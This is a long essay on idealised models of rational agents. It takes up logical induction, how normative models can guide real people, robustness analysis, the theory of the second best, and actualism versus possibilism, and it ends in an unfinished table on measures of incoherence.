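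Under Dutch book arguments, any sure loss is irrational, even one that nobody could foresee. The logical induction criterion allows losses as long as no efficient trader can keep profiting from them forever, but it still leads to certainty about theorems. Suppose a share pays $1 if a provable theorem is true, but its price stays below, say, 90 cents. Once the proof appears, a trader can buy one share every day and gain at least 10 cents each time without risk. Her profit would grow without limit, so the reasoner must eventually raise the price.

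Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm to show that a reasoner could satisfy the criterion. Suppose there are only two traders, and a share in one statement has a price of p dollars. The first trader wants to buy 10 × (0.7 − p) shares and the second 5 × (0.4 − p), where a negative number means selling. At a price of 0.6, the first buys one share and the second sells one. Their orders cancel, so together they cannot gain from the reasoner that day. Since the traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices, prices that balance them always exist, and the algorithm searches for a close enough approximation.

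There are infinitely many possible traders, so the algorithm lists them and includes more of them each day. It limits how much each can lose and combines their orders, with suitable weights, into those of a single "supertrader". It then sets prices at which the supertrader can gain almost nothing. If any one trader made unlimited profits, the supertrader would too, because the total losses of the others are limited. Since the supertrader does not, no trader on the list exploits the reasoner.

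Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the criterion has many attractive consequences. The price of each statement converges, and the final prices obey the probability axioms and give every theorem probability 1. The reasoner also learns patterns before proofs can confirm them. If a program can efficiently write out an endless list of theorems, she learns to give each one a high probability by the day it comes up, even if its proof is still far off. Suppose instead that she is asked about ever more remote digits of π, which no trader can calculate in time. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in them either, her probability that the next one is a 7 approaches 0.1. It is plausible that no efficient trader can find one, but nobody has proved even that a tenth of the digits of π are 7s.

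The algorithm is nevertheless far too slow to use. To keep traders within their limits, it has to value each trader's holdings under all the truth assignments that the proofs so far allow, the kind of check that Cherniak showed to be unmanageable. It has to do this for a growing list of traders and also search for prices that balance all their orders.

The other difficulty is that the guarantees concern the long run, and a faster computer would not change this. A reasoner could set her prices at random for the first million days and still satisfy the criterion if she followed the algorithm's prices afterwards. The criterion therefore does not constrain anyone's credences today about the billionth digit of π. We also cannot calculate in general how long to wait for a price to settle. If we could calculate, for every statement, a day after which its price would stay within 0.1 of its final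 value, we could use the prices to separate the provable statements of arithmetic from the refutable ones. Logicians have proved that no algorithm can do this.

Logical induction partly answers Hooker's charge. The omniscient agent is the limit of a reasoner with finite computing power, which suggests that the idealisation is reversible. But the reasoner's prices do not approach the limit evenly. On any given day she has considered only finitely many statements, and there are infinitely many theorems of which she is far from certain. The theory also gives little guidance on which of them she should think about next, the kind of choice Cherniak accused the traditional theories of leaving out.

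In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extend the approach from belief to action. They consider agents who face an endless series of decisions, including bets on remote digits of π. Efficiently computable hypotheses recommend actions and predict the rewards. A rational agent must test each hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations bring the predicted rewards. If the digits look random to her, she learns to value a bet on them at its expected reward, as if she had a credence of 0.1 in each possible digit. This guarantee, too, holds only in the limit, so it does not apply to a person who faces the choice only once.

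## How a false model of an agent can guide a real one

The cyclist has no exact credences, cannot rank every pair of options and does not know every theorem. The ideal agent in her table differs from her in all these ways, yet most decision theorists think the table gives her a reason to buy insurance. Beck and Jahn ask how it can give her one. The fact that an ideal agent would buy insurance is not enough, they point out, because Machiavelli's description of how an ideal prince would behave gives nobody a reason to behave that way.

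They say that a model successfully guides someone if, by following its verdicts, she would act in accordance with a reason that the model provides. This definition is modest, since other reasons may outweigh the model's reason and she need not think in the model's terms. A road map does not guide in this sense, because it helps a driver reach a place she already has reason to go to but does not give her a reason to go there.

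### Models as arguments

One answer is that a model works like an ordinary argument about what to do. Beck and Jahn give this example:

1. You ought to live healthily.
2. You cannot live healthily without regular exercise.
3. Therefore, you ought to exercise regularly.

The first premise is normative, so defending it requires showing that you have reason to live healthily, whether or not you actually live that way. The second is factual and needs evidence. On this account, a model's normative idealisations correspond to the first premise and its descriptive idealisations to the second. The expected utility model would give the cyclist a reason to insure if she ought to have transitive preferences and the other assumptions were true of her.

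But the other assumptions are not true of her. If you could stay healthy by diet alone, the argument about exercise would have a false factual premise and would give you no reason to exercise. Modellers, in contrast, assume continuity knowing that it is probably false of most people, and they need it to derive some of their results. The account also makes it hard to see why anyone would put such assumptions into a normative model, because mathematical convenience is not evidence for a premise.

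Beck and Jahn argue that useful idealisations are not always close to the truth, so a model's false assumptions cannot always be defended as close enough. For example, biologists who study evolution with game theory assume infinite populations, and it is unclear how a herd of 4,000 deer could be approximately infinite.

Their main objection is that the repair is circular. How close the assumptions must be to the truth depends on the model's purpose, which for a normative model is to give correct advice. So it seems that a user must already know the correct advice to judge whether the assumptions are close enough, and then she does not need the model. The model could help only someone who was confident enough in its advice to approve the assumptions, but not confident enough to act on that advice. Past success does not remove the difficulty. Accurate predictions give an economist some justification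 for using the same assumptions again, but they do not show that the assumptions are nearly true. The ideal gas model, for example, works well even though it treats molecules as having no size.

This objection seems too strong. Suppose again that the cyclist can say only that the chance of a theft is between 5 and 8 per cent. Insuring is better for every number in that range, and she can work this out without first knowing whether she should insure. Her argument then has a true factual premise, that her confidence lies in this range, and a normative premise, that she should take an option whose expected utility is higher throughout the range.

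Against proposals like this one, Beck and Jahn argue that replacing an idealisation always changes some of a model's verdicts, so a modeller has to know which verdicts ought to stay the same. If we replace continuity with the assumption that preferences change in steps, for instance, there may no longer be a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that is exactly as good as Bangkok. But the cyclist has only one question, and she can check whether the answer changes. She still depends on the assumptions she has not checked, including that expected utility is the right way to compare her options. The argument account can therefore explain why she should accept a particular piece of advice after such a check, but it does not justify trusting the model in general.

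### Models as extensions of earlier judgements

On Beck and Jahn's "extending account", a model summarises many verdicts that we already have good reason to accept, and so reveals a pattern in them. If a new verdict fits the pattern, that is some reason to accept it too. Similarly, if a shopper's past choices are consistent in certain ways, an economist can summarise them with a single utility function and use it to predict the next purchase. Beck and Jahn reject the idea that a model merely directs us to verdicts that we can justify without it, since the model would then be dispensable.

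Their example is a student of decision theory who has so far agreed with the verdicts of expected utility models. She takes part in an experiment like the one by Bleichrodt and colleagues, in which participants ranked safe and risky medical treatments. To see how the account would apply to her, suppose that she is sure of three judgements:

- Ten more years of life for certain are exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of 20 years and a 40 per cent chance of immediate death.
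- Fifteen years for certain are exactly as good as an 85 per cent chance of 20 years and a 15 per cent chance of immediate death.
- Ten years for certain are better than a two-thirds chance of 15 years and a one-third chance of immediate death.

If immediate death has utility 0 and 20 years have utility 1, the first two judgements give 10 years a utility of 0.6 and 15 years a utility of 0.85. The model then reproduces the third judgement, which we did not use to set the utilities, because 2/3 × 0.85 is about 0.57. Now her doctor offers her either 10 years for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 15 years, again with immediate death as the alternative, and she has no idea which to prefer. The risky treatment has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68, so according to the model she should choose it. On the extending account she has some reason to do so, because this verdict fits the judgements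 she already trusts. (A serious application would need many more than three.)

On this account, idealisations are useful because they let a few simple assumptions reproduce many verdicts, and they can do this even if they are false of the student. None of the assumptions has to be a norm. But Beck and Jahn admit that the resulting reason is weak and depends on what the student already believes. Someone who stands by the Allais preferences after careful thought has two firm judgements that no expected utility model can reproduce together, so she has less reason to follow such a model. The student also needs another way to justify the judgements she starts with.

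Roussos finds the account unsatisfactory for three reasons. First, Beck and Jahn do not justify the step from familiar cases to new ones. Scientists who extend a pattern usually have an explanation for it, such as a mechanism they expect to keep working. Second, the account provides no way to identify the cases in which a model is reliable. Third, even where a model's verdicts are correct, the account does not explain why. On this account, a machine-learning system fitted to the student's judgements would count as a successful normative model, even if nobody understood how it produced its outputs.

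The treatment example shows how serious the first of these doubts is. Under a rival rule, the risk of death the student should accept depends only on how many years she stands to gain. Her first two judgements set the limits at 40 per cent for ten extra years and 15 per cent for five. The rule also reproduces her third judgement, because that treatment's 33 per cent risk for five extra years is above the limit. But it forbids the treatment her doctor is offering, which has a 20 per cent risk for the same gain. Both rules fit every judgement she was sure of, yet they give opposite advice about the doctor's treatment.

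Beck and Jahn leave open what to do when two models extend the same judgements differently. In this case there is good reason to prefer expected utility, because the rival rule ignores what the student would lose by dying. She has more to lose if her alternative is a guaranteed 15 years of life rather than 10, so it makes sense for her to accept only a smaller risk for the same gain. Counting the judgements that each model fits could not have given us this reason to trust one model's assumptions over the other's. A good fit is evidence for a model, but relying on it in new cases also requires grounds for thinking that some of its assumptions express norms. Roussos gives normative idealisations this role because he thinks they help to explain the norms that a model yields.

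### Why formal epistemology might have to be modelling

Roussos offers what philosophers of science call a rational reconstruction of formal epistemologists' method, a description that fits their practice while making it as defensible as possible. He does not claim that they think of themselves as modellers. His argument is a dilemma, which he calls "modelling or bust".

Suppose Bayesian epistemology is instead a theory, a system of universal claims that its supporters mean literally. They must decide whether each assumption is a norm. If even one is not a norm, the theory contains a falsehood, and they have no method for preventing it from affecting their conclusions. If all of them are norms, the theory faces a long list of counterexamples. For instance, it would require the cyclist to have a credence in every proposition before she had any evidence about it. If she learned something that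 had never occurred to her, she would be irrational unless she had already decided exactly how surprising it would be.

Defenders can respond in several ways, but Roussos argues that these responses lead back to modelling. They could apply the theory only to agents who have complete and exact credences, much as the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa justifies completeness of preference. But that is one of Musgrave's justifications for an idealisation, and the restricted theory covers hardly anyone. They could say that they do not endorse logical omniscience and are leaving it to other researchers, but their results may still depend on it, and dividing the labour does not show which ones do. Or they could call Bayesianism unfinished, but then it is unclear why anyone should accept its present results.

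Weirich's conditional principles offer a better way to avoid Roussos's argument, since they can be literally true even though no agent has unlimited powers of thought. But a theorist who applies them to the cyclist still has to argue that the cyclist's differences from the ideal agent do not matter, which is a modeller's task. Roussos's argument therefore succeeds against anyone who wants to draw conclusions about real people.

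Modellers in science rely on what the philosophers Roman Frigg and James Nguyen call a key. Like the key to a map, it specifies which features of the model to attribute to the target. A Bayesian's key might restrict the model to uncertainty about empirical facts and exclude uncertainty about mathematics. The philosopher Clark Glymour often objected to Bayesianism by deriving something absurd from it, but this is no objection if the key already marks the absurd result as an artefact. Defenders of Bayesianism also can no longer infer that rational people must have some property merely because the agents in the best available model have it. Modellers could declare every awkward case outside the model's domain once someone has raised it, so Roussos asks them to state the domain in advance.

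### Robustness and the voting paradox

To write a good key, a modeller must find out which results depend on the idealisations. In a *sensitivity analysis*, she varies a number in the model and checks how the results change. In a *robustness analysis*, she compares models that idealise differently and looks for results they have in common. She could also remove the idealisations one by one, but Roussos doubts that this will often be possible, because even scientists often find it very difficult.

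His best example comes from the theory of voting. Three voters rank three options as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle although each voter's are transitive. To estimate how often this happens, theorists have often assumed an "impartial culture", in which every voter is equally likely to have any of the possible rankings, whatever the others think. With three options there are six rankings, so three voters can combine them in 6³ = 216 ways. A cycle arises only if the voters hold ABC, BCA and CAB between them, in any of six arrangements, or ACB, CBA and BAC, in another six. The chance of a cycle is therefore 12/216, or about 5.6 per cent. As the electorate grows,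 the chance rises towards

1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088

and it is higher still with more options. When William Gehrlein showed in a 1983 paper that cycles become more likely in larger populations, the result caused concern that democracy might be irrational. Yet according to empirical work that Roussos cites, real cycles are rare.

Roussos traces the conflict to the impartial culture, which combines the norm that a democracy should allow its citizens any ranking they like with the convenient assumption that all rankings are equally likely. The assumption does not follow from the norm. In an appendix to a 2001 paper with Robert Goodin, Christian List proved that suitable systematic departures from equal chances, however slight, make the probability of a cycle approach zero as the number of voters increases. He concluded that an impartial culture is "a rather unstable limiting case".

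Suppose each voter has a 20 per cent chance of the ranking ABC and a 16 per cent chance of each of the other five. She then has a 52 per cent chance of preferring A to B, and likewise for B to C and for A to C. Among 101 voters, luck can easily reverse these majorities. Among 10,001 voters it almost never does, and the chance of a majority cycle is below one in 10,000. In an impartial culture, where all six rankings are equally likely, luck decides every majority however many people vote.

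List's word "suitable" is important, because other slight departures have the opposite effect. Suppose ABC, BCA and CAB each have a 20 per cent chance, and the other three rankings share the remaining 40 per cent equally. Each voter then has a 53 per cent chance of preferring A to B, and likewise for B over C and for C over A. In a large enough electorate, a cycle is almost certain. The proof therefore doesn't establish that democracies are safe from cycles, but it does show that the figure of 8.8 per cent is an artefact and that estimating how common cycles are requires evidence about which way voters lean.

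Roussos expects this kind of test to be harder in philosophy, where few assumptions are numbers that a modeller can vary. Sometimes she can construct a range of intermediate assumptions, as Amartya Sen did in a 1970 paper on welfare. Earlier work had assumed either that we can compare different people's gains and losses exactly or that we cannot compare them at all. Sen studied the cases in between. Suppose we can say only that a unit of Ann's welfare counts for between half and twice as much as a unit of Ben's. A policy that gives Ann 10 units and takes 4 from Ben increases total welfare on any weighting in that range, because Ann's gain is worth at least 5 of Ben's units. If Ben loses 8 units instead, whether total welfare increases depends on the weighting. Assuming an exact comparison is therefore a harmless idealisation for the first policy but not for the second.

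### Coherent extendibility

A modeller can also keep an idealisation and change what she takes it to mean. Suppose the cyclist is more confident that she will have a puncture this year (A) than that someone will steal her bicycle (B), and more confident of B than of her insurer going bankrupt (C). She has never compared A with C, but transitivity seems to require her to be more confident of A than of C. If gaps in her opinions are rational, this gap should not be a mistake.

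According to the *coherent extendibility* thesis, which Roussos finds in work by Richard Jeffrey and James Joyce, the agent may leave A and C unranked as long as there is a coherent way to fill all the gaps in her confidence ranking. She meets this condition, since she could become more confident of A than of C. If she instead became more confident of C than of A, her ranking would contain a cycle and violate the requirement.

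Adding a fourth proposition, D, shows that the requirement is not trivial. Suppose she is more confident of A than of B, of B than of C, of C than of D, and of D than of A, but has compared neither A with C nor B with D. Every group of three propositions includes a pair she has not compared, so checking the groups one at a time would not reveal a violation of transitivity. But she cannot coherently fill in the missing comparisons. Her comparisons with B would require her to be more confident of A than of C, while her comparisons with D would require the reverse. A similar requirement was the most plausible replacement for completeness of preference in the case of the graduate choosing between medicine and the orchestra.

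On this reading, the numbers in the model represent one way of completing the cyclist's opinions, and completeness is neither a norm nor a description of her. Credences of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.001 in A, B and C would fit her comparisons, but so would 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, so the modeller should not rely on the exact values. The modeller can rely on c(A) > c(B), because it holds in every completion. The interpretation is unsuitable where the gaps in an agent's opinions matter, for example in a study of how people choose between careers they cannot compare.

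### Whether ideal models have any authority

These methods help separate a model's norms from assumptions made for convenience, but they assume that the model contains some norms. Woods (1997), in *The Normative Impotence of Ideal Models*, doubts that an ideal model can give its laws any authority. People often break the supposed laws of rational choice. Theorists respond that the laws hold without exception in an ideal model, and that people are rational to the extent that they approximate it. But these theorists then face what Woods calls the bootstrapping problem: they need a reason to choose this model over others, and the only reason available is that it contains the laws they favour.

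Woods gives the deliberately absurd example of a law that whenever someone makes a claim in an argument, the opponent will beg the question against it. Real opponents often don't. A theorist could still describe an ideal model in which they always do, but nobody would conclude that good debaters beg the question. Woods thinks that decision theorists are drawn to a similar inference. They define rationality by their axioms, so anyone who violates the axioms is irrational by definition, and they conclude that the axioms are norms for everyone. But the definition covers only the agents in the model. A model's mathematical power doesn't make its results norms either, as when economists assume that goods are infinitely divisible so that they can use calculus.

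Woods is right that a theorist cannot create a norm by stipulation, but the best argument against circular preferences relies on an example rather than an ideal model. A professor pays $20 for a contract she could have kept for nothing, and the reader judges whether that makes sense by her own standards. Woods could accept this argument, since he allows that a theory's norms may be sound even if its ideal models are superfluous. But the models are not superfluous when they reveal consequences that nobody had noticed. The student, for example, could not tell from her earlier judgements which treatment to choose until she worked out the utilities. Woods's argument is more damaging if those judgements are poor, because a model that extends them will also extend their mistakes.

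A more radical response to the guidance puzzle is to deny that decision theory should guide anyone. In *The End of Decision Theory*, Weatherson holds that the theory describes how a certain kind of idealised decider decides, and that its purpose is to explain real behaviour. An economist might use it to explain why cyclists buy more insurance in streets with many thefts. Ideal cyclists would do so because their expected losses are higher, and real cyclists may be similar enough for the explanation to work even if none of them calculates anything. Weatherson thinks decision theory is useful when the differences between real and ideal deciders are small enough to ignore in an explanation, but he denies that we should try to be more like the ideal decider.

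A model can be useful as advice even where it fails as an explanation. Suppose a customer regularly pays £10 to insure a phone against a 1 per cent chance of losing £300. A model in which he maximises expected money does not explain his purchases, because his expected loss without insurance is only £3. The same calculation could still help him decide whether to keep buying the cover. He might continue because he values the peace of mind, or stop because he had never realised how unlikely a loss was. In either case, he can use the model to deliberate without resembling the agent in it.

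Ideal agents can also serve as benchmarks. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, accepts that people lack complete information, well-defined preferences and unlimited cognitive capacity. But researchers usually do not know how far any particular person falls short, so they can use an idealised agent to set an upper bound on performance and to measure the value of information, such as a chart or an explanation.

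The cyclist's credences about thieves show how this works. She had a credence of 0.2 that a gang was working in her street. Without further information, an ideal agent with her credences and utilities buys insurance, at an expected utility of −45. If a reliable police report settles whether there is a gang, this agent insures only if there is one, and the expected utility before reading the report is

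0.2 × (−45) + 0.8 × (−25) = −29

By the ideal agent's own credences, no way of using the report can do better than hers, and the information is worth 16 to her. If real cyclists with the same credences and utilities averaged −40 after reading the report, they would be 11 short of the best average it makes possible. The police might then try to write the report more clearly. The model would have given them practical guidance without requiring anyone to reason as the ideal agent does.

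### Norms for perfect believers

Carr also thinks ideal epistemology is worthwhile even if it gives us little direct advice. *Why Ideal Epistemology?* extends the example of Kerry's library books. A library has a rule about returning books on time, rules for people who break it, and further rules for those who fail to pay their fines. A description of a perfect borrower would not include these later rules, but they are the ones that guide someone like Kerry. Likewise, a person who has forgotten some of her evidence cannot update on all of it, and the relevant norm for her is to update on what she remembers.

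According to Carr, the first rule is worth studying separately because only ideal norms are "normatively robust", meaning that they don't depend on convention or on the context in which someone applies them. Evaluations of real people depend on both. We excuse people for forgetting things but not for overestimating their own driving, although both failings are common and people can reduce both with effort. Carr sees no sharp boundary between limitations that excuse people and limitations that count as irrational, and any precise line could have been drawn elsewhere.

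Carr also discusses an imaginary mathematician who infers directly from the axioms of arithmetic that every natural number is the sum of four squares. This is a theorem of Lagrange's, so the inference can never lead from truth to falsehood. Yet we would normally call the mathematician's belief a lucky guess. Carr's explanation is that people need shared rules of inference to trust one another's conclusions and can manage only a small number of them, so communities settle on a few and treat the rest as irrational. Perfect believers could adopt every valid rule and would not need to choose among them.

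The contrast is convincing for deductive logic, but less so for learning from experience. Carr imagines two people who see only quokkas with black noses. One needs to see 23 before becoming 80 per cent confident that all quokkas have black noses, and the other needs only 19. Unlimited computing power would not settle which of them is right. If only a convention can settle it, then some norms for perfect believers are conventional too, as Carr concedes in a note on versions of Bayesianism that prescribe a single correct response to any evidence.

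In *Normative Modeling*, Titelbaum (2021) asks whether we can model clusters of normative truths as scientists model parts of nature. Such a model has a framework for building it, an interpretation that connects its formulas to the subject, and a domain in which it applies. On this view, a model succeeds by fitting the truths about what the cyclist ought to believe or do, so a false description of her is not in itself a problem. This standard is clear, but Roussos points out that in practice modellers have to test their models against considered judgements, as they do on Beck and Jahn's account.

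### Modest modelling

In his 2023 book on idealisation in epistemology, Daniel Greco distinguishes ambitious modellers, who hope for a single accurate account of a subject, from modest ones, who are content with a collection of partial models, and he recommends modesty. Roussos's (2024) review, *Daniel Greco's Idealization in Epistemology*, singles out the discussion of evidence that later turns out to be unreliable as one of the book's clearest arguments.

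Suppose the cyclist reads in a newspaper that a gang is stealing bicycles in her street. If a modeller treats "there is a gang" as what the cyclist has learned, conditionalisation gives it a credence of 1, and no later conditionalisation can lower that. But the next day the newspaper explains that it meant a street of the same name in another town. A modest modeller can build a new model in which the cyclist learned only that the newspaper had reported a gang, so that she can become less confident that there is one when she reads the correction. This model will fail too if she discovers that she misread the newspaper. An ambitious modeller would regard that as a defect, but Greco thinks a model of one problem need not handle every way the problem might continue.

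Modesty suits someone who wants advice, since she needs a model only for the decision in front of her, but it leaves her responsible for choosing that model. Greco thinks that she has to rely on good judgement and should not expect systematic rules. If the cyclist suspects that the newspaper is careless, she should not use a model in which its reports are certain, but she cannot learn this from the model's own formulas. Modest modellers can still reject models, and Greco advises critics of an idealised model to offer a better one. Removing an idealisation may not improve a model. For example, game theorists often assume that players have common knowledge of some fact, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Greco notes that stopping after a few levels, which may seem more realistic, makes a player's state of mind more complex on at least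 one measure.

In another review of the book, *Idealization in epistemology*, Thorstad reports this point with approval but thinks Greco is not modest enough about Bayesianism. Greco argues that models with credences can do everything that models with all-or-nothing belief can do, and that people with limited powers can manage by using small-world versions. Thorstad replies that psychologists still disagree about whether human reasoning works with probabilities. The evidence is worse for Bayesian models of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. People monitor their own memory and reasoning differently from other people's, which is puzzling if the same probabilistic process does both. Most researchers attribute much of this self-monitoring to feelings, such as the feeling of having made an error. Thorstad concludes that Bayesian models may be right in some domains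 and wrong in others. This matters for advice as well as prediction, because someone who relies on such a feeling to decide when to stop deliberating may have no credence for a Bayesian adviser to work with.

Their other disagreement is about what a person believes when her beliefs conflict. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran east–west, that the nearby railway ran north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Many philosophers would divide his mind into internally consistent fragments that guided him on different occasions. Greco instead represents Lewis as having a single consistent set of beliefs, but which set depends on the modeller's purpose. We use one model to explain why Lewis took the street to go east and another to explain why he took the railway to go north.

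Thorstad accepts that a model can guide someone's own deliberation even if she has no attitudes exactly like those in it. Judging another person's rationality is harder on Greco's view. Many philosophers hold that inconsistent beliefs are irrational, but it is unclear how that standard could apply if whether someone's beliefs are consistent depends on a modeller's purposes. Thorstad suggests that Greco might borrow from quasi-realists, who try to preserve ordinary evaluative language without positing evaluative facts. The same difficulty affects advice. Lewis had a good reason to check a map because his three beliefs could not all be true, but a model that represents his beliefs as consistent omits that reason.

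## Whether real agents should try to approximate the ideal

An expected utility table can help a cyclist choose an insurance policy without making her any more like the ideal agent. Many theorists go further and hold that if an ideal agent has coherent credences or complete preferences, real people should have them too, or come as close as they can. But someone who corrects one departure from the ideal but not the others may end up worse off.

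Suppose a gamble costs 35 and gives a 0.4 chance of a prize worth 100. It returns 40 on average, so an ideal agent takes it. A real gambler habitually doubles probabilities and halves the value of prizes.

| Habits she still has | Probability | Prize | Her estimate | Pays 35? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 100 | 40 | Yes |
| Both | 0.8 | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| Halving prizes | 0.4 | 50 | 20 | No |
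| Doubling probabilities | 0.8 | 100 | 80 | Yes |

If a friend corrects only her habit of doubling probabilities, she becomes more like the ideal agent but turns down a gamble that would have gained her 5 on average. If the friend corrects only her habit of halving the value of prizes, she still takes this gamble, but she would now pay up to 80 for it. It is best to correct both habits, because they do not always cancel out. She cannot double a 0.9 chance of winning, so she would treat it as a certainty and value the gamble at 50 when it is worth 90.

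### The theory of the second best

Economists call this kind of difficulty a problem of the second best. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general theorem about it in 1956. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, notes that the published article contained numerous errors and that both men later reprinted a corrected version.

Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, separates the mathematics from its economic use. The model has some quantities x₁, …, xₙ, a function F to maximise, and a constraint G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 that limits which combinations are possible. Write Fᵢ for the rate at which F changes as xᵢ increases, and Gᵢ for the corresponding rate for G. At the best possible combination,

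Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ for every i

In an economy, the left side is the rate at which consumers can exchange good i for good n without loss of welfare. The right side is the rate at which producers can switch from making one to making the other. If the two rates differed, a change in production would increase welfare. Now suppose that something prevents the first good from meeting its condition, so that

F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ, where k is not 1

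Maximising F again under this extra constraint gives new conditions:

Fᵢ/Fₙ = bᵢ × Gᵢ/Gₙ

Each bᵢ depends on how the quantities interact and usually differs from 1. Lipsey and Lancaster concluded that the other ideal conditions, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable".

Lancaster's illustration was an economy with three sectors. The first is competitive, the second is a monopoly that the government cannot change, and the third is a monopoly whose price the government regulates. In an ideal economy every price would equal marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. But the second sector's price is stuck above that level, so the best price for the third sector is generally above marginal cost too.

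The exception to the theorem is that the old conditions still hold if F and G are separable, which means roughly that the quantities contribute to value and use resources independently of one another. Wiens calls this a very restrictive assumption for an economy with thousands of products.

Wiens points out that the theorem is more surprising than some familiar illustrations suggest. In one, a driver whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce may prefer a black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, although the Ford has more of the ideal features. The theorem is more surprising because it covers cases where small changes in the quantities make only small differences to the value. Under its conditions, getting as near as possible to the ideal can be a mistake even in cases with a structure similar to the following one. A doctor prescribes an ounce each of two medicines and explains that more is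 always better up to that dose, so a patient naturally assumes that anyone who can't take the full dose should get as near to it as possible. Wiens suggests that the theorem may also apply to rules for imperfect believers, but leaves that application to others.

The gambler's estimates show how this might happen. If she multiplies probabilities by a and prizes by b, her estimate is ab times the correct one. The ideal is a = 1 and b = 1, but if b is stuck at ½, the best value of a is 2. The two factors are not separable, because the effect of one error depends on the size of the other. The example is not a strict instance of the theorem, which assumes that the quantities trade off against each other, as they would if she had only one free evening to work on both habits.

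In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, Schwarz argues that the result does little to show that we should stop trying to get close to an ideal. It concerns the ratios at which quantities should trade off, and does not imply that each quantity should differ from its ideal level. It also doesn't apply to separable quantities, and Schwarz thinks that things valuable in themselves are separable. If so, the total value of a state is a sum:

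V(x₁, …, xₙ) = V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ)

He finds it plausible that, if more of each good is always better, the best achievable state is also the closest to the ideal in the amounts of those goods. This may not hold when more is not always better. For example, if the ideal amount of something is 7 and we can reach only amounts below 6, the best of these might be 2.

Schwarz's defence is reasonable, but it offers little practical guidance. When we can increase one good only by reducing another, we can't tell which state is closest to the ideal until we know how much each good matters, and once we know that, we also know which state is best. The ideal agent's features are also not obviously valuable in themselves. An accurate probability helps the gambler only through the choices it leads to, and these also depend on how she values the prize. Lipsey (2012) writes in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best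 Theory* that the theory of second best established that the effect of any one policy change on welfare depends on its context. The effect of correcting one of the gambler's habits depends on context too.

### Professor Procrastinate

A person can also create a second-best problem for herself if she could do everything the ideal agent would do but will in fact do only the first part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) presents the standard case, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in 1986. A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper. If he agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job. If he declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If he agrees but does not review it, the student will get no job. He is able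 to write the review, but if he agreed, he would freely choose not to.

An ideal professor would agree and write the review. *Possibilists* hold that Procrastinate also ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts he can perform. *Actualists*, including Jackson and Pargetter, hold that he ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing would.

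Possibilists can appeal to the principle that someone who ought to do both A and B ought to do A. It seems that Procrastinate ought to agree to write the review and then write it, so by this principle he ought to agree. Jackson and Pargetter reject the principle. They accept that he ought to agree and write the review, but deny that he ought to agree, given that he won't write it. Many people find this too lenient, since his own laziness seems to release him from an obligation.

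Douglas Portmore's *securitism* is one of several compromises. It takes into account what Procrastinate could ensure by forming an intention now. He should agree to write the review if a firm resolution today would get it written, and decline if no resolution he could make today would. *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought* (2015) classes this view as a new form of actualism and rejects it. *Hybridists* distinguish two kinds of "ought". Timmerman describes a practical "ought" that takes a person's shortcomings into account. In this sense, she sometimes ought to do something wrong now to keep herself from doing something worse later, though her moral obligation can still be to do the best she can.

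*Probabilism* develops a further reply, that there may be no fact yet about what Procrastinate would freely do, only a probability. Suppose a first-rate job is worth 100, a second-rate one 60 and no job 0. On the simplest version of this idea, he should then agree if the chance that he will write the review is above 60 per cent.

For someone who wants advice, the hybridist answer seems best. Procrastinate should decline if he has good evidence about his own habits, though he could and should have done better. Even possibilism gives limited support to imitating the ideal agent, since possibilists consider only what a person can do. The cyclist can't learn every logical truth even if she tries, so a possibilist has no reason to tell her to act as though she will.

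### Distance from coherence

The best-developed case for approximating the ideal concerns credences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, the statistician Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief coherent if they are not open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. She will pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if the claim is true, and another 60p for one that returns £1 if it is false. She pays £1.20 and receives £1, so she loses 20p whatever happens. With credences of 0.51 and 0.51, she would lose only 2p. The second pair looks better than the first, although neither is coherent.

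Lyle Zynda defended this kind of comparison in *Coherence as an Ideal of Rationality* (1996). He compared the believer to a machinist whose customer has ordered a cylindrical part. No part will be a perfect cylinder, but some are closer than others, and the specification gives the machinist a reason to improve his tools. Zynda's measure identifies which of a person's credences are coherent when taken together. One person is closer to the ideal than another if her coherent credences include all of the other's and more. The measure does not depend on the size of an error, so it does not rank credences of 0.51 and 0.51 in two incompatible propositions above credences of 0.99 and 0.99.

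Julia Staffel prefers numerical measures of incoherence. One option is the size of the largest sure loss, but a bookmaker can multiply any loss by raising the stakes, so the measure has to cap them. With at most £1 at stake on each claim, the credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have an incoherence of 0.2. The smallest total change that would make them coherent, such as lowering each to 0.5, is also 0.2.

In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), Glauber De Bona and Staffel measured the distance between a person's credences and the nearest coherent ones in terms of accuracy. A common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between her credences and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. If the claim is true, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 score

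(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52

and a lower score is better.

| Credence in claim | Credence in negation | Sure loss | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
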